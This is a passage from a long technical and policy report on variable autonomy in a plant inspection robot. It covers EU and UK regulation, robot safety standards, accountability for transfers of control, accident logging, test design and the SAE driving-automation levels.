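| AI that finds the quickest route | Not if other software reliably prevents collisions | A bad route would only waste time |
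| A fixed threshold for changing level | The AI Act probably does not apply | People wrote the rule, and the software only carries it out |

The learned switcher's classification is based on how the draft treats failure, which includes timing errors. The closest example in the draft is AI that keeps a car in its lane. Even if its maker intends it only to improve the driving experience, it is a safety component if it could realistically, not just theoretically, steer the car into a collision.

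The table implies that a team could avoid the high-risk rules by replacing a learned control switcher with a fixed threshold, even if the threshold caused more accidents. The Machinery Regulation would still apply, but the team would no longer have to meet some of the AI Act's requirements on testing, records and oversight.

The second condition depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, which lists products that face stricter assessment. The list includes machines in which self-evolving systems based on machine learning perform safety functions. A person detector that keeps learning in the plant clearly fits, but the missing definition makes it less clear whether one that stopped learning before delivery does. The manufacturer cannot avoid the classification by choosing an assessment that relies on its own checks and harmonised standards, because the European Commission treats this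 as a choice of procedure that does not change the risk category.

The use-based route covers, among other things, AI that serves as a safety component in supplying electricity. The inspection robot's operator currently judges the state of the valves. If the plant let AI decide whether a valve was safe, that AI might be high-risk by this route, even if the software that drives the robot was not.

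### Human oversight after the Digital Omnibus

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is going wrong, resist trusting it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy.

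In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Article 14 therefore no longer binds a manufacturer whose AI is high-risk only because it is part of a machine.

The requirements are due to return by another route. The European Commission must add rules to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on oversight and record-keeping. The main dates are now as follows:

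| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems classified by their use |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements for machinery must apply by this date |

A robot sold in 2027 could therefore have a safety function based on machine learning without having to meet Article 14 or its replacement. It would still have to meet the general machinery rules, so the gap is in the specific rules on oversight. The team would be wise to design for Article 14 now, because adding an override or a log later could be expensive.

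The Digital Omnibus also leaves out some duties of the organisation that uses the robot. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. That duty is not among the provisions that the new machinery rules must reflect, most of which concern the manufacturer. National and EU workplace safety laws still require employers to train people, but they were not written for a supervisor who may have to start driving the robot at short notice.

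Oversight and machine safety can also conflict. Article 14 favours a person who can override the software, while the Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous machine to perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives it an order. If the inspection robot mistakes a shadow for a person and stays stopped in a doorway, an operator who can override the detector could move it, but the same override could let them drive it into a real person they had not seen.

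The team can reduce this conflict by treating a stop command differently from an order to move. The operator should always be able to stop the robot. To move it past something the detector classifies as a person, the operator should have to switch to remote driving, confirm from the camera that nobody is there, and proceed very slowly. The new machinery rules could usefully specify whether this is enough.

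### Standards for industrial and service robots

It is easier for a manufacturer to show that it meets the law if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one the EU has formally accepted. The authorities then presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Until harmonised standards for AI in machinery exist, the Digital Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on the harmonised standards for the AI Act. If neither kind exists, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the state of the art.

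Suppliers of robots like the inspection robot have no agreed warning time for transfers of control, so each has to work out and defend its own. Two assessors could therefore reasonably reach different conclusions about the same design.

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218 (2025 edition), covers robot arms, so it would become relevant if the plant added an arm to the inspection robot. It separates manual from automatic operation and requires a secure way of choosing between them. It also follows the principle of a single point of control, which prevents someone elsewhere from starting a robot while a worker is operating it locally. In manual operation at reduced speed, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the worker has to hold down an enabling switch.

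These rules mainly protect a worker standing beside the arm. If the worker lets go of the switch in alarm, or grips it too hard, the arm stops. But an operator controlling the arm remotely from the control room could hold the switch down without knowing that anyone was near it. The single point of control also settles conflicts between two people better than conflicts between a person and the software. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" accurately describes a level of autonomy at which the person and the software are both steering.

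ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots. It recognises manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, which are closer to the inspection robot's three levels, and it treats a wrong autonomous decision as a hazard. Its revision extends it to service robots. But a robot that inspects pipes among trained staff is very different from one that helps people at home. The inspection robot works in a setting like an industrial robot's but moves and makes decisions like a service robot, so neither standard fits it well.

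Adding an arm would make this harder. The team might apply ISO 10218 to the arm and borrow from ISO 13482 for the base, but the arm could then be in "manual" while the base was in "autonomous". The team would have to decide for itself whether an operator moving the arm was also responsible for where the base took it.

### Responsibility under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

EU machinery law mostly sets duties that the manufacturer must meet before anyone uses the robot. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also deals with who is responsible at a particular moment. It covers road vehicles and would not apply inside the plant, but it shows how a law can handle transfers of control.

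For some authorised vehicles, the Act creates a role called the "user-in-charge". This is a person in the vehicle who could drive while an authorised feature is driving. If the car breaks a speed limit while the feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is generally not guilty of the offence. A company known as the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

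When the vehicle asks the user to take over, the protection continues for a set transition period. Responsibility then passes to the user, whether or not they have responded. Vehicle rules also set takeover periods, but those determine what the car must do while it waits. Compensation is handled separately. Under a 2018 law, the insurer usually pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

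Under the Act, a vehicle is travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The plant could not simply copy this rule, because in shared control the operator is steering and would be responsible even if the software caused the accident by swerving. The rule could also make responsibility in autonomous navigation depend on whether the operator was watching closely enough to intervene, so an operator might be better off legally by looking away.

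The Act avoids some of these problems by relying on a small number of legal roles and a formal authorisation for each vehicle. A plant's own rules could do something similar, for example by making the supplier answerable for the software's steering corrections and giving the operator responsibility only after a fixed transition period. Such an agreement would allocate costs between the plant and the supplier, but it could not cancel a worker's legal rights.

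### The argument that variable autonomy makes responsibility clearer

Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy can help people keep meaningful human control over a system. Meaningful human control is an idea from debates about autonomous weapons, where it means that people make the critical decisions and bear responsibility for them. A person's presence is not enough, because an operator who approves every turn of the inspection robot has little real control if the camera image is too blurred to show what is ahead.

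The version of meaningful human control they use has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the situation, such as the presence of an injured person. The second, tracing, requires the system's actions to be traceable to at least one person who understood and accepted their responsibility.

Methnani and colleagues argue that a system with variable autonomy works well only if its designers decide who can transfer control of what, to whom, when and why. To decide this, designers have to give each person a defined role and the information needed to carry it out. Developers, bystanders and policymakers need roles, as well as operators. After an accident, these definitions make it possible to identify who should answer for what happened, which the paper calls "accountability by design".

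Methnani and colleagues use a credit card, the Apple Card, as their worked example. In 2019, customers complained that it gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. Staff could not explain the decisions, and customers had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints. Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy would have given a named member of staff the information and authority to take over a disputed decision.

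The example shows the value of clear roles, but it is weaker evidence for variable autonomy. An ordinary appeals process with well-informed staff could have achieved much the same result. A lender also has days to review a decision, while the inspection robot's operator may have only seconds.

A more basic difficulty is that the argument depends on designers defining roles, and they can skip that step. The inspection robot's software could change the autonomy level whenever a number crosses a threshold, and it would work to some extent even if nobody had written down who was responsible after each change. Variable autonomy gives designers a good reason to define roles but does not force them to. The argument is convincing if they do, as the team did in its specification.

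### The objection that transfers blur responsibility

Reinmund and colleagues ask how to design variable autonomy responsibly, rather than how to use it to make systems responsible. One of their questions is who should be accountable if control can change unexpectedly.

The concern is greatest just after a change of control, when the operator is formally in control but may not yet understand the situation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has called this a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over.

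In the Birmingham experiment with a real robot, the level of autonomy changed about once every 23 seconds under mixed initiative. Operators made most of the changes themselves and presumably knew about them. If each of the software's 3.4 changes per run left the operator confused for 8 seconds, responsibility would be in doubt for about 27 seconds of a run of nearly six minutes, or 8% of the time. The true figure would be lower if some of those changes gave control to the software, and higher if an operator needed longer to recover.

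The number of transfers of control therefore matters less than who starts them and whether the other side is ready. Ten transfers requested by the operator could be easier to account for than one that the software makes without warning. A fixed level of autonomy would avoid transfers but would not necessarily make responsibility clear, since it would also be hard to fairly blame an operator who nominally supervises a robot but cannot influence it.

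Methnani and colleagues' argument is more convincing than the objection when a robot transfers control according to written rules and records each transfer. The objection is stronger when the robot changes its level of autonomy unpredictably, or when its designers treat pressing "accept" as proof that the operator understood.

### Assessing whether a decision can be traced to a person

It would help to measure how well a particular design meets the tracing condition. For their 2024 paper *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen and colleagues held a focus group on how to assess meaningful human control when people and robots divide tasks during a fire. They proposed a method for measuring whether decisions could be traced to a person, but did not measure this themselves.

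Under the proposed method, firefighters work with a robot in a simulation. Researchers score traceability from the firefighters' actions and answers during and after the exercise. They use situation awareness and performance as objective signs that a person can understand and work with the robot. They then interview the firefighters to find out why things happened as they did and how to improve the division of tasks.

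The interviews are important because a good outcome may not show who was in control. If the inspection robot avoids a worker, the operator may have seen the worker and steered away, or the software may have swerved while the operator was looking elsewhere. In the second case, the operator had little control over the outcome.

The focus group also favoured treating meaningful human control as a matter of degree. The plant could then compare two designs by staging the same transfer of control with each and asking operators, a few seconds later, who was steering and what they were responsible for. The plant would still have to decide what score was acceptable, and according to the study, designers of variable autonomy lack metrics for this.

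Verhagen later applied the method in an experiment on how an agent allocates moral decisions. The experiment showed that researchers can carry out the method, but it took place in a simulated environment, so it cannot establish how well the method works in a burning building or a nuclear plant.

### What the log must record

Investigators need a record from the robot to establish what happened in a particular accident, because an advance assessment of its design cannot show this. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store what the robot sensed and relevant information about its internal state, so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions. Both later contributed to Reinmund and colleagues' guidelines for variable autonomy.

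An ordinary flight recorder stores the pilots' inputs and the aircraft's behaviour, and a robot with variable autonomy needs the equivalent for both the operator and the software. It also needs a record of each transfer. The inspection robot's log should contain at least the following:

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The level in force, and who may steer and stop at that level | Who had authority |
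| The trigger for each change, with the sensor readings | Why the level changed |
| When each side sent and received a request, an acceptance and a confirmation | Whether the transfer was complete |
| The operator's commands, the software's corrections and the final command to the motors | Whose input moved the robot |
| The camera images and messages on the operator's screen | What the operator could have known |
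| The robot's place and speed, and the radio delay | Whether the plant had approved that level there |
| The operator's login, the software version and any changes to settings | Which person and which software were involved |

If the operator steered left and the software steered right, a single log entry such as "shared control" would not be enough for investigators. They would need both commands and the rule for combining them. They would also need to know whether the screen displayed the correction, because the operator might have mistaken it for a fault and steered against it.

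The control room's clock and the robot's also have to agree. If the control room's clock is one second ahead, the log could show an operator accepting control at the moment of a collision when they had really accepted it a second earlier. The robot should regularly measure and record the difference between the clocks.

The law requires only part of this. Under the Machinery Regulation, machines must collect evidence of changes to their software. Manufacturers must enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems, they must also enable a record of safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year. Neither the log nor the record is specifically required to identify who was in control, and both exist "exclusively" to show the authorities that the machine complies.

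The plant should therefore not assume that it can use the compulsory records to settle a dispute with an operator. It should set up an accident log with its own stated purpose, limits on access and a retention period. Otherwise the log could be used to monitor how fast each operator works. IEEE 7001 has a separate transparency scale for accident investigators, which could help the plant set a target for the log.

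One year may also be too short. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the *EU AI Act and Machinery Compliance Dossier*. An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim after learning about the damage, the defect and who is liable. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The plant could delete routine data sooner but should keep the data from the minutes around any injury or near-miss.

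### An ambiguous accident

Suppose the inspection robot is moving at 0.5 metres per second in shared control when dust blinds its distance sensors. A worker is kneeling 1.2 metres ahead. The software asks the operator to take over, the operator accepts, and the robot hits the worker. Messages take 0.2 seconds in each direction. The complete log, with all times on the robot's clock, is as follows:

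| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The software detects the sensor fault and requests a change to remote driving |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds in the control room |
| 1.4 s | The operator presses "accept" |
| 1.6 s | The robot receives the acceptance, and the software stops helping with obstacles |
| 1.8 s | The operator's screen shows "remote driving" |
| 2.4 s | The robot hits the worker |

A basic log would show that the robot entered remote driving at 1.6 seconds and hit the worker at 2.4 seconds. The supplier could say that the operator was in control, and the log would support this.

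The messages make that conclusion look unfair. The operator's screen confirmed the change only 0.6 seconds before the collision. A stop command would have taken 0.2 seconds to arrive, so the operator had less than 0.4 seconds to read the screen and react, even if the robot could stop instantly. By comparison, drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over.

The operator may still bear some responsibility, because they were already steering in shared control and were supposed to watch for obstacles the sensors missed. If the camera images show the worker in plain view for five seconds before the fault, the operator should probably have stopped, but they had no realistic chance to do so if dust also covered the lens.

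The delay suggests another cause. The round trip took 0.4 seconds, within the plant's 0.5-second limit for shared control but over its 0.3-second limit for remote driving, so the software should not have offered to change to remote driving. It should have stopped the robot as soon as it detected the fault, when there were still 1.2 metres to spare. The Machinery Regulation requires a remote-controlled machine to stop if it detects a fault in a safety-related part. The supplier might reply that the robot was not purely remote-controlled at the time, or that the distance sensors were only a driving aid.

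On these facts, whoever designed the change of level seems to bear most of the responsibility. But the log cannot show whether the supplier ignored the 0.3-second limit or the plant forgot to mention it. To find out, the investigators would need the specification the plant sent with its order.

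## Testing the design and comparing it with others

The software in that accident offered a switch to remote driving over a link too slow for it. One test run with a blinded sensor and a delayed signal could have exposed the mistake before delivery. Tests should also let the plant compare two suppliers' robots. Published studies of variable autonomy are a poor model for such comparisons because they use different measures, and even the same measure has different meanings across studies.

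### How researchers have tested variable autonomy

Of the 42 papers that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, 28 describe experiments in which people operated a robot. Half of these took place in virtual environments, and many of the others used artificial settings such as indoor obstacle courses. Simulation is a sensible start because researchers can repeat a fault exactly and nobody gets hurt in a crash, but it leaves out whatever the programmers did not think of. In the Birmingham experiments, for example, the conflicts over reading signs appeared only with a real robot in a real building.

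In 11 of the experiments, the participants were students at the researchers' own universities. In 5 they were members of the research team, and in 1 they came from the lead author's institution. The other 11 papers do not make clear how the researchers found their participants. (The review gives some of these counts out of 27 instead of 28, so one of them may be slightly off.) None of the experiments clearly tested people who operate robots for a living. Members of the research team are an especially poor substitute because, unlike the plant's operators, they know when the software tends to fail and can take over just in time.

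The operator was also the only role anyone studied, so these experiments cannot show whether a worker in the corridor would understand the inspection robot, or whether a maintenance engineer could find the cause of a bad transfer.

Some experiments compared variable autonomy with remote driving, some compared it with other fixed levels of autonomy, and some compared changes of level made by the operator with changes made by the software. In 16 experiments each person tried every condition, in 3 each person tried only one, and 3 had a single participant. The design of the remaining 6 was not reported.

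Workload was the only thing researchers often measured in the same way, with nine of the papers using the NASA Task Load Index. Reinmund and colleagues found only two experiments that used other established questionnaires, one for situation awareness and trust and the other for how fluently the person and the robot worked together. Other researchers wrote their own questions. Where errors meant collisions, researchers used task success to measure safety, so a robot that missed a worker by a centimetre could still have received the highest safety score.

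The review also found no interviews or similar evidence about people's experience of these robots. This is partly because it searched for papers on designing and building variable autonomy. That search would have left out some qualitative work, although the reviewers knew of none on the subject.

### One log, four readings

Suppose the inspection robot's log for a ten-minute run shows 12 changes of autonomy level and 70% of the time spent in autonomous navigation. Studies in the review interpreted figures like these in four ways. Schaefer and colleagues took them to show how much operators relied on the automation, and Hester and colleagues took them to show trust. Muszynski and colleagues, and Roehr and Shi, used them to measure the efficiency of the interaction, while Valero-Gomez and colleagues used them to measure its effectiveness.

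The table applies each reading to the invented log. The verdicts are illustrations and do not come from those studies.

| Reading | 70% of the time in autonomy | 12 changes of level | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The operator leaves most of the driving to the software | The operator often stops relying on it | Fairly heavy reliance, which is good only if the software deserves it |
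| Trust | The operator trusts the robot | The trust keeps wavering | Explain the robot better |
| Interaction efficiency | The operator had to drive for only three minutes | Each change took some attention | Reduce the number of changes |
| Interaction effectiveness | Both partners did part of the work | The team adapted to the conditions | Leave the design alone |

Two teams could draw different conclusions from the same numbers in the log. A team that read them as a sign of efficiency might raise the threshold for changing the autonomy level, while a team that read them as a sign of effectiveness would leave it unchanged.

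The totals are not enough to tell which team is right. If the robot started and finished in autonomous navigation and otherwise used only remote driving, the operator had control six times, for 30 seconds on average. The operator may have stopped at six valves for a closer look, as the mission plan intended. An oversensitive trigger may have handed over control in six places where the robot could have carried on. Or a nervous operator may have taken over six times for no good reason. In the first case the robot works well, in the second it needs a better trigger, and in the third it needs a better display or a better-trained operator. To tell these cases apart, the team has to know who started each change, why, and whether the robot needed help at that point.

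### Whether practice has improved

Two later reviews suggest that the same problems persist. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy*, which covers 38 papers, found that researchers still measure workload mainly by asking people to report it, and seldom use biometric or other objective data. A questionnaire at the end of a run gives one score for the whole run, so it could miss a few seconds of overload during a transfer of control, when the operator may be most likely to make a mistake. This research also neglects communication delays and changing surroundings, which makes such moments even less likely to show up in tests.

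Hagenow and colleagues surveyed 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024. The NASA index was again the most common measure, but many papers also introduced measures specific to their own task. Forty-one papers had fewer than two participants, and the rest had a median of 10. By a conventional calculation, a study in which 10 people each try two designs has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about as large as its standard deviation, which measures how much the difference varies from person to person. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 34 people.

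A study can be good even with few participants. Hagenow and colleagues note that small studies often used experts, such as surgeons. Ten surgeons may reveal more about a surgical robot than forty students would.

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, though people would use such robots for months or years. Some early difficulties would disappear with practice, but new ones might appear later. One example in the survey is a robot that makes good coffee but terrible tea, so its owner gradually gives up tea. At the plant, operators might start to neglect the valves that are hard for the robot to reach, and a one-hour test would not show this.

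Comparing these reviews with the 2024 review cannot show a trend, because they cover different kinds of research and partly overlapping periods. The survey of shared control also left out the main conference on human-robot interaction, where user studies may well be larger. But neither review gives any sign that researchers have settled on common tests.

### A better test plan

The team should compare the variable-autonomy robot with each of its own levels used alone. Suppose a route consists of a corridor and a pump room. Remote driving takes 6 minutes in the corridor and 4 in the pump room, or 10 in total. Autonomous navigation takes 4 and 4.5, or 8.5 in total. With variable autonomy, the robot uses the faster level in each place but takes a minute to switch between them, so the total is 9. A comparison with remote driving alone would show a 10% improvement but would not show that autonomous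 navigation alone was faster still. The Birmingham experiment with a real robot had this limitation, since its only fixed level was remote driving.

Average speed in good conditions is also a weak reason to choose variable autonomy, because its main purpose is to cope when conditions change. The team should therefore test all four arrangements (variable autonomy and the three fixed levels) in normal conditions, with dust on the sensors, and with a delayed radio signal. Each operator would complete 12 runs of 15 minutes, or three hours in total. The team should spread these runs over several days to see the effects of practice, and vary their order so that practice does not favour one arrangement.

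Faults should come without warning, and some runs should have none, because operators who expect a fault will watch for it more closely than they would on an ordinary shift. The delay should sometimes exceed the limit the plant has approved for the current level. The robot should then stop or refuse to change level, even if the operator could have coped.

The operators should be people who do this work, including some who have never used the robot. One plant may have too few suitable operators, so the supplier might have to recruit from several. For bystanders, the team could adapt the signals experiment suggested earlier by having maintenance workers stand behind a barrier and judge whether the robot will stop for a dummy in its path.

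The team should use the validated questionnaires and interviews that Reinmund and colleagues recommend, and compare the trust scores with the robot's performance in the same runs.

The team should report every transfer of control, including those that failed or that nobody answered, because an average hides the cases that matter most. If 19 transfers take 4 seconds each and one takes 60, the average is only 6.8 seconds, but a robot that kept moving during the 60-second transfer could have hit someone.

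### Standard tests for response robots

Robots for bomb disposal and emergency response already have common tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology leads development of more than 50 test methods, which ASTM International publishes as standards. According to NIST's *Ground Robot Tests*, each test has four elements: an apparatus that anyone can build cheaply, a procedure for the operator to follow, a metric, and a definition of what counts as a fault. Results from different places and times can therefore be compared directly, unlike those in research on variable autonomy.

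NIST distinguishes a standard test method from a "standard robot". The tests specify how to measure a robot but not how to design it, so users, developers and test administrators could agree on them without first agreeing on which robot is best. Buyers have used the ground robot tests to specify more than $60 million of purchases.

The tests usually aim to show 80% reliability with 80% confidence, which takes 10 to 30 repetitions depending on the number of failures. By a standard calculation, a robot meets this threshold with no failures in 10 attempts, at most one in 20, or at most three in 30. That may be enough for climbing stairs, but a robot that failed one transfer of control in five would be unacceptable in a nuclear plant. Showing 99% reliability with the same confidence would take 161 successful transfers in a row. Sponsors of the tests can set a stricter threshold, but they must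 pay for the extra runs.

The tests are also useful because they separate the robot's performance from the operator's. *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (Jacoff, 2022) describes mission success as the robot's capabilities plus the remote operator's proficiency. The developer provides an expert whose rate counts as 100%, and other operators are scored as a percentage of that rate. A plant operator who completes six tasks in the time the expert completes ten scores 60%. If two robots do equally well with experts, but the plant's operators score 80% with one and 40% with the other, the second robot is probably harder to learn. The plant would have missed this if it had seen only the supplier's demonstration.

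Testers also follow rules that would suit variable autonomy. Under NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots*, a set of slides, the operator must be unable to see or hear the robot, and the robot's configuration must stay the same for the whole set of tests. For the inspection robot, that configuration should include the thresholds for changing autonomy level. Otherwise a supplier could adjust the software to make the robot more cautious for a safety test, then faster for a speed test.

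The existing tests would need additions, though. In the random maze test, NIST records the completion time and the number of ramps the robot crosses, so a robot that changed autonomy level twenty times could get the same score as one that never did. In the scope DIN Media lists for a related search test, a remote operator typically controls everything, although the robot may have assistive or autonomous features.

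A transfer test could use the same four elements. The apparatus would be a corridor with a movable obstacle, and the procedure would have the robot call an operator who was busy with another task. The metrics would be the time until the operator's first correct action and the share of transfers that succeeded. Faults would include a collision or an operator being wrong about who had control. NIST does not intend its tests to surprise anybody, but a transfer is much easier when the operator knows when it will happen, unlike in real use. The testers could publish the kinds of fault in advance but choose the time of the transfer at random.

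### Safety cases under UL 4600

Good scores do not establish that the robot is safe at this plant. The US standard UL 4600 addresses this problem with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

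For transfers from autonomous navigation to remote driving, the plant's safety case might make four claims:

1. The software detects its limits in time.
2. The robot stops while it waits for an answer.
3. The operator understands the situation before steering.
4. If nobody answers, the robot reaches a safe place.

UL 4600 assumes that the product operates without human supervision. According to ULSE's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), the standard generally covers whether the machine carries out a change of control properly, but not risks that depend on the human operator's performance. It would therefore help with the first, second and fourth claims but not the third, which is probably the hardest to support. The plant could still use the same method for the third claim, with the transfer test results as evidence.

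The standard also requires teams to keep checking their claims once the product is in use. They do this with safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains as measurements with a threshold, each linked to a claim. The plant could require the operator's first correct action to come within 10 seconds in at least 99% of transfers. If 9 of 400 transfers in a month took longer, the figure would be 97.75%, and the plant would have to treat the third claim as false, even if nobody had been hurt. A claim can also be false while its indicator meets the threshold. Operators might respond within 10 seconds, for instance, and still be wrong about which way the robot was facing.

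A safety case alone does not make robots comparable. UL explains that the standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address but sets no pass mark, so one supplier could choose a threshold of 99% and another 95%. The assessor must be independent but can work for the supplier, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the text. Safety cases would work well with standard tests. If both suppliers had to support the third claim with results from the same transfer test, the plant could compare the evidence even though the arguments differed.

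### Why the evidence stays weak

Suppose a committee wants to recommend either human or mixed initiative for robots with unreliable radio links. It finds one study that favours each. The studies used different tasks, participants and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement, so the committee can only advise designers to match the initiative to the context. This advice doesn't recommend a test, so the next research team invents its own, and its results are just as hard to combine with the others. Without agreed measures, the evidence stays too weak to support agreement on guidelines.

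Small studies make this worse. Four experiments with 10 people each would have 40 participants in total, more than the 34 needed to detect the smaller difference mentioned earlier. But researchers could combine the results only if the tasks and measures were similar enough, and differences between the robots would still make the combined result less clear. At present, each experiment is too small by itself and does little to strengthen the others.

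In *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?*, Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues point out that the wider field of human-robot interaction has no standard for reporting studies, unlike psychology or healthcare. They cite a review of 18 conferences that published such studies in 2022. Only two had guidelines to promote transparency and reproducibility.

Lack of agreement is only one cause, however. Questionnaires for situation awareness and trust had existed since around 1990, but most of the experiments in the 2024 review did not use them. Three hours of testing with a dozen nuclear operators is expensive, and researchers can evidently publish a new control switcher without it. They might also ignore a common set of measures unless journals or buyers required it.

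Agreeing on measures should still be easier than agreeing on designs, as the tests for response robots show. Researchers in human-robot interaction have begun a similar effort with IEEE P3108, a draft recommended practice for studies with human participants. According to the IEEE Standards Association, its scope includes selecting participants and properly documenting existing questionnaires and metrics. In *Call for Reviewers*, Bagchi (2026) expected the document to be 65 to 70 pages long and planned to submit it for publication that year.

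The group behind the draft has also produced an online form for reporting studies. Holthaus and colleagues asked nine researchers with award-winning or nominated papers to try it. Seven agreed that a compulsory form would benefit reviewers, and six that it would benefit authors. The sample was small, and the volunteers may have been unusually keen on the idea. The form covers participants, variables, hypotheses and the running of the study, but has no section for transfers of control. Researchers could complete it and still report only "12 changes of level", so those working on variable autonomy would need to add a section recording who started each transfer, why, and whether it succeeded.

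## Deciding whether one shared guideline would help

A common reporting form would make studies easier to compare, but it would not help anyone build a robot. Many researchers assume that an agreed design guideline would help. The car industry is a good place to check this assumption, because for more than ten years its companies, regulators and researchers have used one document to describe levels of automation.

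### How the car industry agreed on its levels

SAE International, an association of engineers, issued J3016, its taxonomy of driving automation, in January 2014. According to the current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the committee largely adopted levels that Germany's highway research institute, BASt, had already published. It added a level for full automation and otherwise tried to change only what was necessary. The carmakers' international organisation then aligned its own version with SAE's, and ISO joined the work in 2018.

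The levels describe who does what while a feature is switched on:

| Level | Who drives | Who responds if the software cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person, while software handles either steering or speed | Person |
| 2 | Software handles steering and speed, and the person supervises | Person |
| 3 | Software, under approved operating conditions | Person, when the software asks |
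| 4 | Software, under approved operating conditions | Software |
| 5 | Software, wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive | Software |

J3016 assigns levels to individual features, not to whole cars. One car could have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 system for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and use them at different points in a trip. The level also describes the role the designers intended, whatever people do in practice, so someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still the person who should take over.

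These definitions would suit the inspection robot badly. Remote driving would be Level 0, because J3016 does not count it as automation. Shared control would probably be Level 0 too, because the robot's software corrects the steering only near obstacles, and J3016 excludes momentary interventions such as emergency braking. Autonomous navigation would be Level 4 if the robot could always reach a safe stop by itself. In both of the earlier examples where the robot hit something, it had just changed from shared control to remote driving, which would probably not count as a change of level on this scale.

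### What the agreement achieved

J3016 made it easier to write laws. The US Department of Transportation used its six levels in a policy on automated vehicles, and according to Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here's Why That Matters* reported that the April 2025 crash-reporting order covers Levels 2 to 5. A bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) defines automated driving systems by the same levels.

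Other technical documents build on the definitions in J3016, so the groups writing them did not have to start by arguing about what "automated" means. ISO's *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, a working draft on assessing vehicles after deployment, takes its definition of an automated driving system from the ISO version of J3016. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) relies on J3016 for its account of the driving task.

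Companies use the levels more selectively. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that carmakers mention them in publicity and use them internally to set rough goals for a new model. Engineers doing detailed work talk about specific features instead, as do policymakers writing detailed requirements. The owner's manuals in the study, which covered Level 2 systems, used the makers' own product names.

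None of this shows that J3016 made cars safer, since the technology was improving anyway.

### The critics and the defenders

J3016 does not explain how to design a transfer of control. An analyst at S&P Global Mobility complained that it does not define a successful handover, and called it "just a description of automation, not guidelines". J3016 states that it imposes no requirements. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the committee chair defends this approach, arguing that J3016 should work like a constitution while other SAE groups add the detail.

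This division of labour can work, but only if somebody writes the detailed rules. A UN regulation, for instance, set the rule that a car must wait at least 10 seconds for its driver. If robot designers agreed only on a set of levels, the plant would still have no warning time to specify in its order.

Critics also object that people misread the middle levels. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any car with a Level 3 system was on sale there. They also cite a study in which researchers tested alternative names for the levels and found no ideal ones for Levels 2, 3 and 4. Some companies advertise "Level 2+", although J3016 rules out fractional or qualified levels. J3016 also states that a higher level is not necessarily better, but numbers from 0 to 5 look like a ranking.

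The best defence of J3016 is that its levels are not the only source of the public's confusion. Carmakers chose names such as "Autopilot", which a clearer standard would not stop them from using, and research has found that names containing "auto" make drivers feel less responsible. Another defence is that the public's confusion doesn't matter because the committee wrote J3016 for experts. This is only partly convincing, because the document lists media and public discourse among the fields in which it should be useful.

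*We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, a 2021 Streetsblog SF opinion piece, makes the more serious accusation that the industry left J3016 ambiguous enough to exploit. Its example is a company that tests more advanced technology on public roads but avoids regulation by calling it Level 2, on the grounds that a test driver is watching. Under J3016, this classification is explicitly incorrect, because the level depends on what the designers intend the finished feature to do. Enforcement therefore seems a bigger problem than the wording. SAE cannot punish a company for misusing a voluntary standard, so a regulator has to check the claim.

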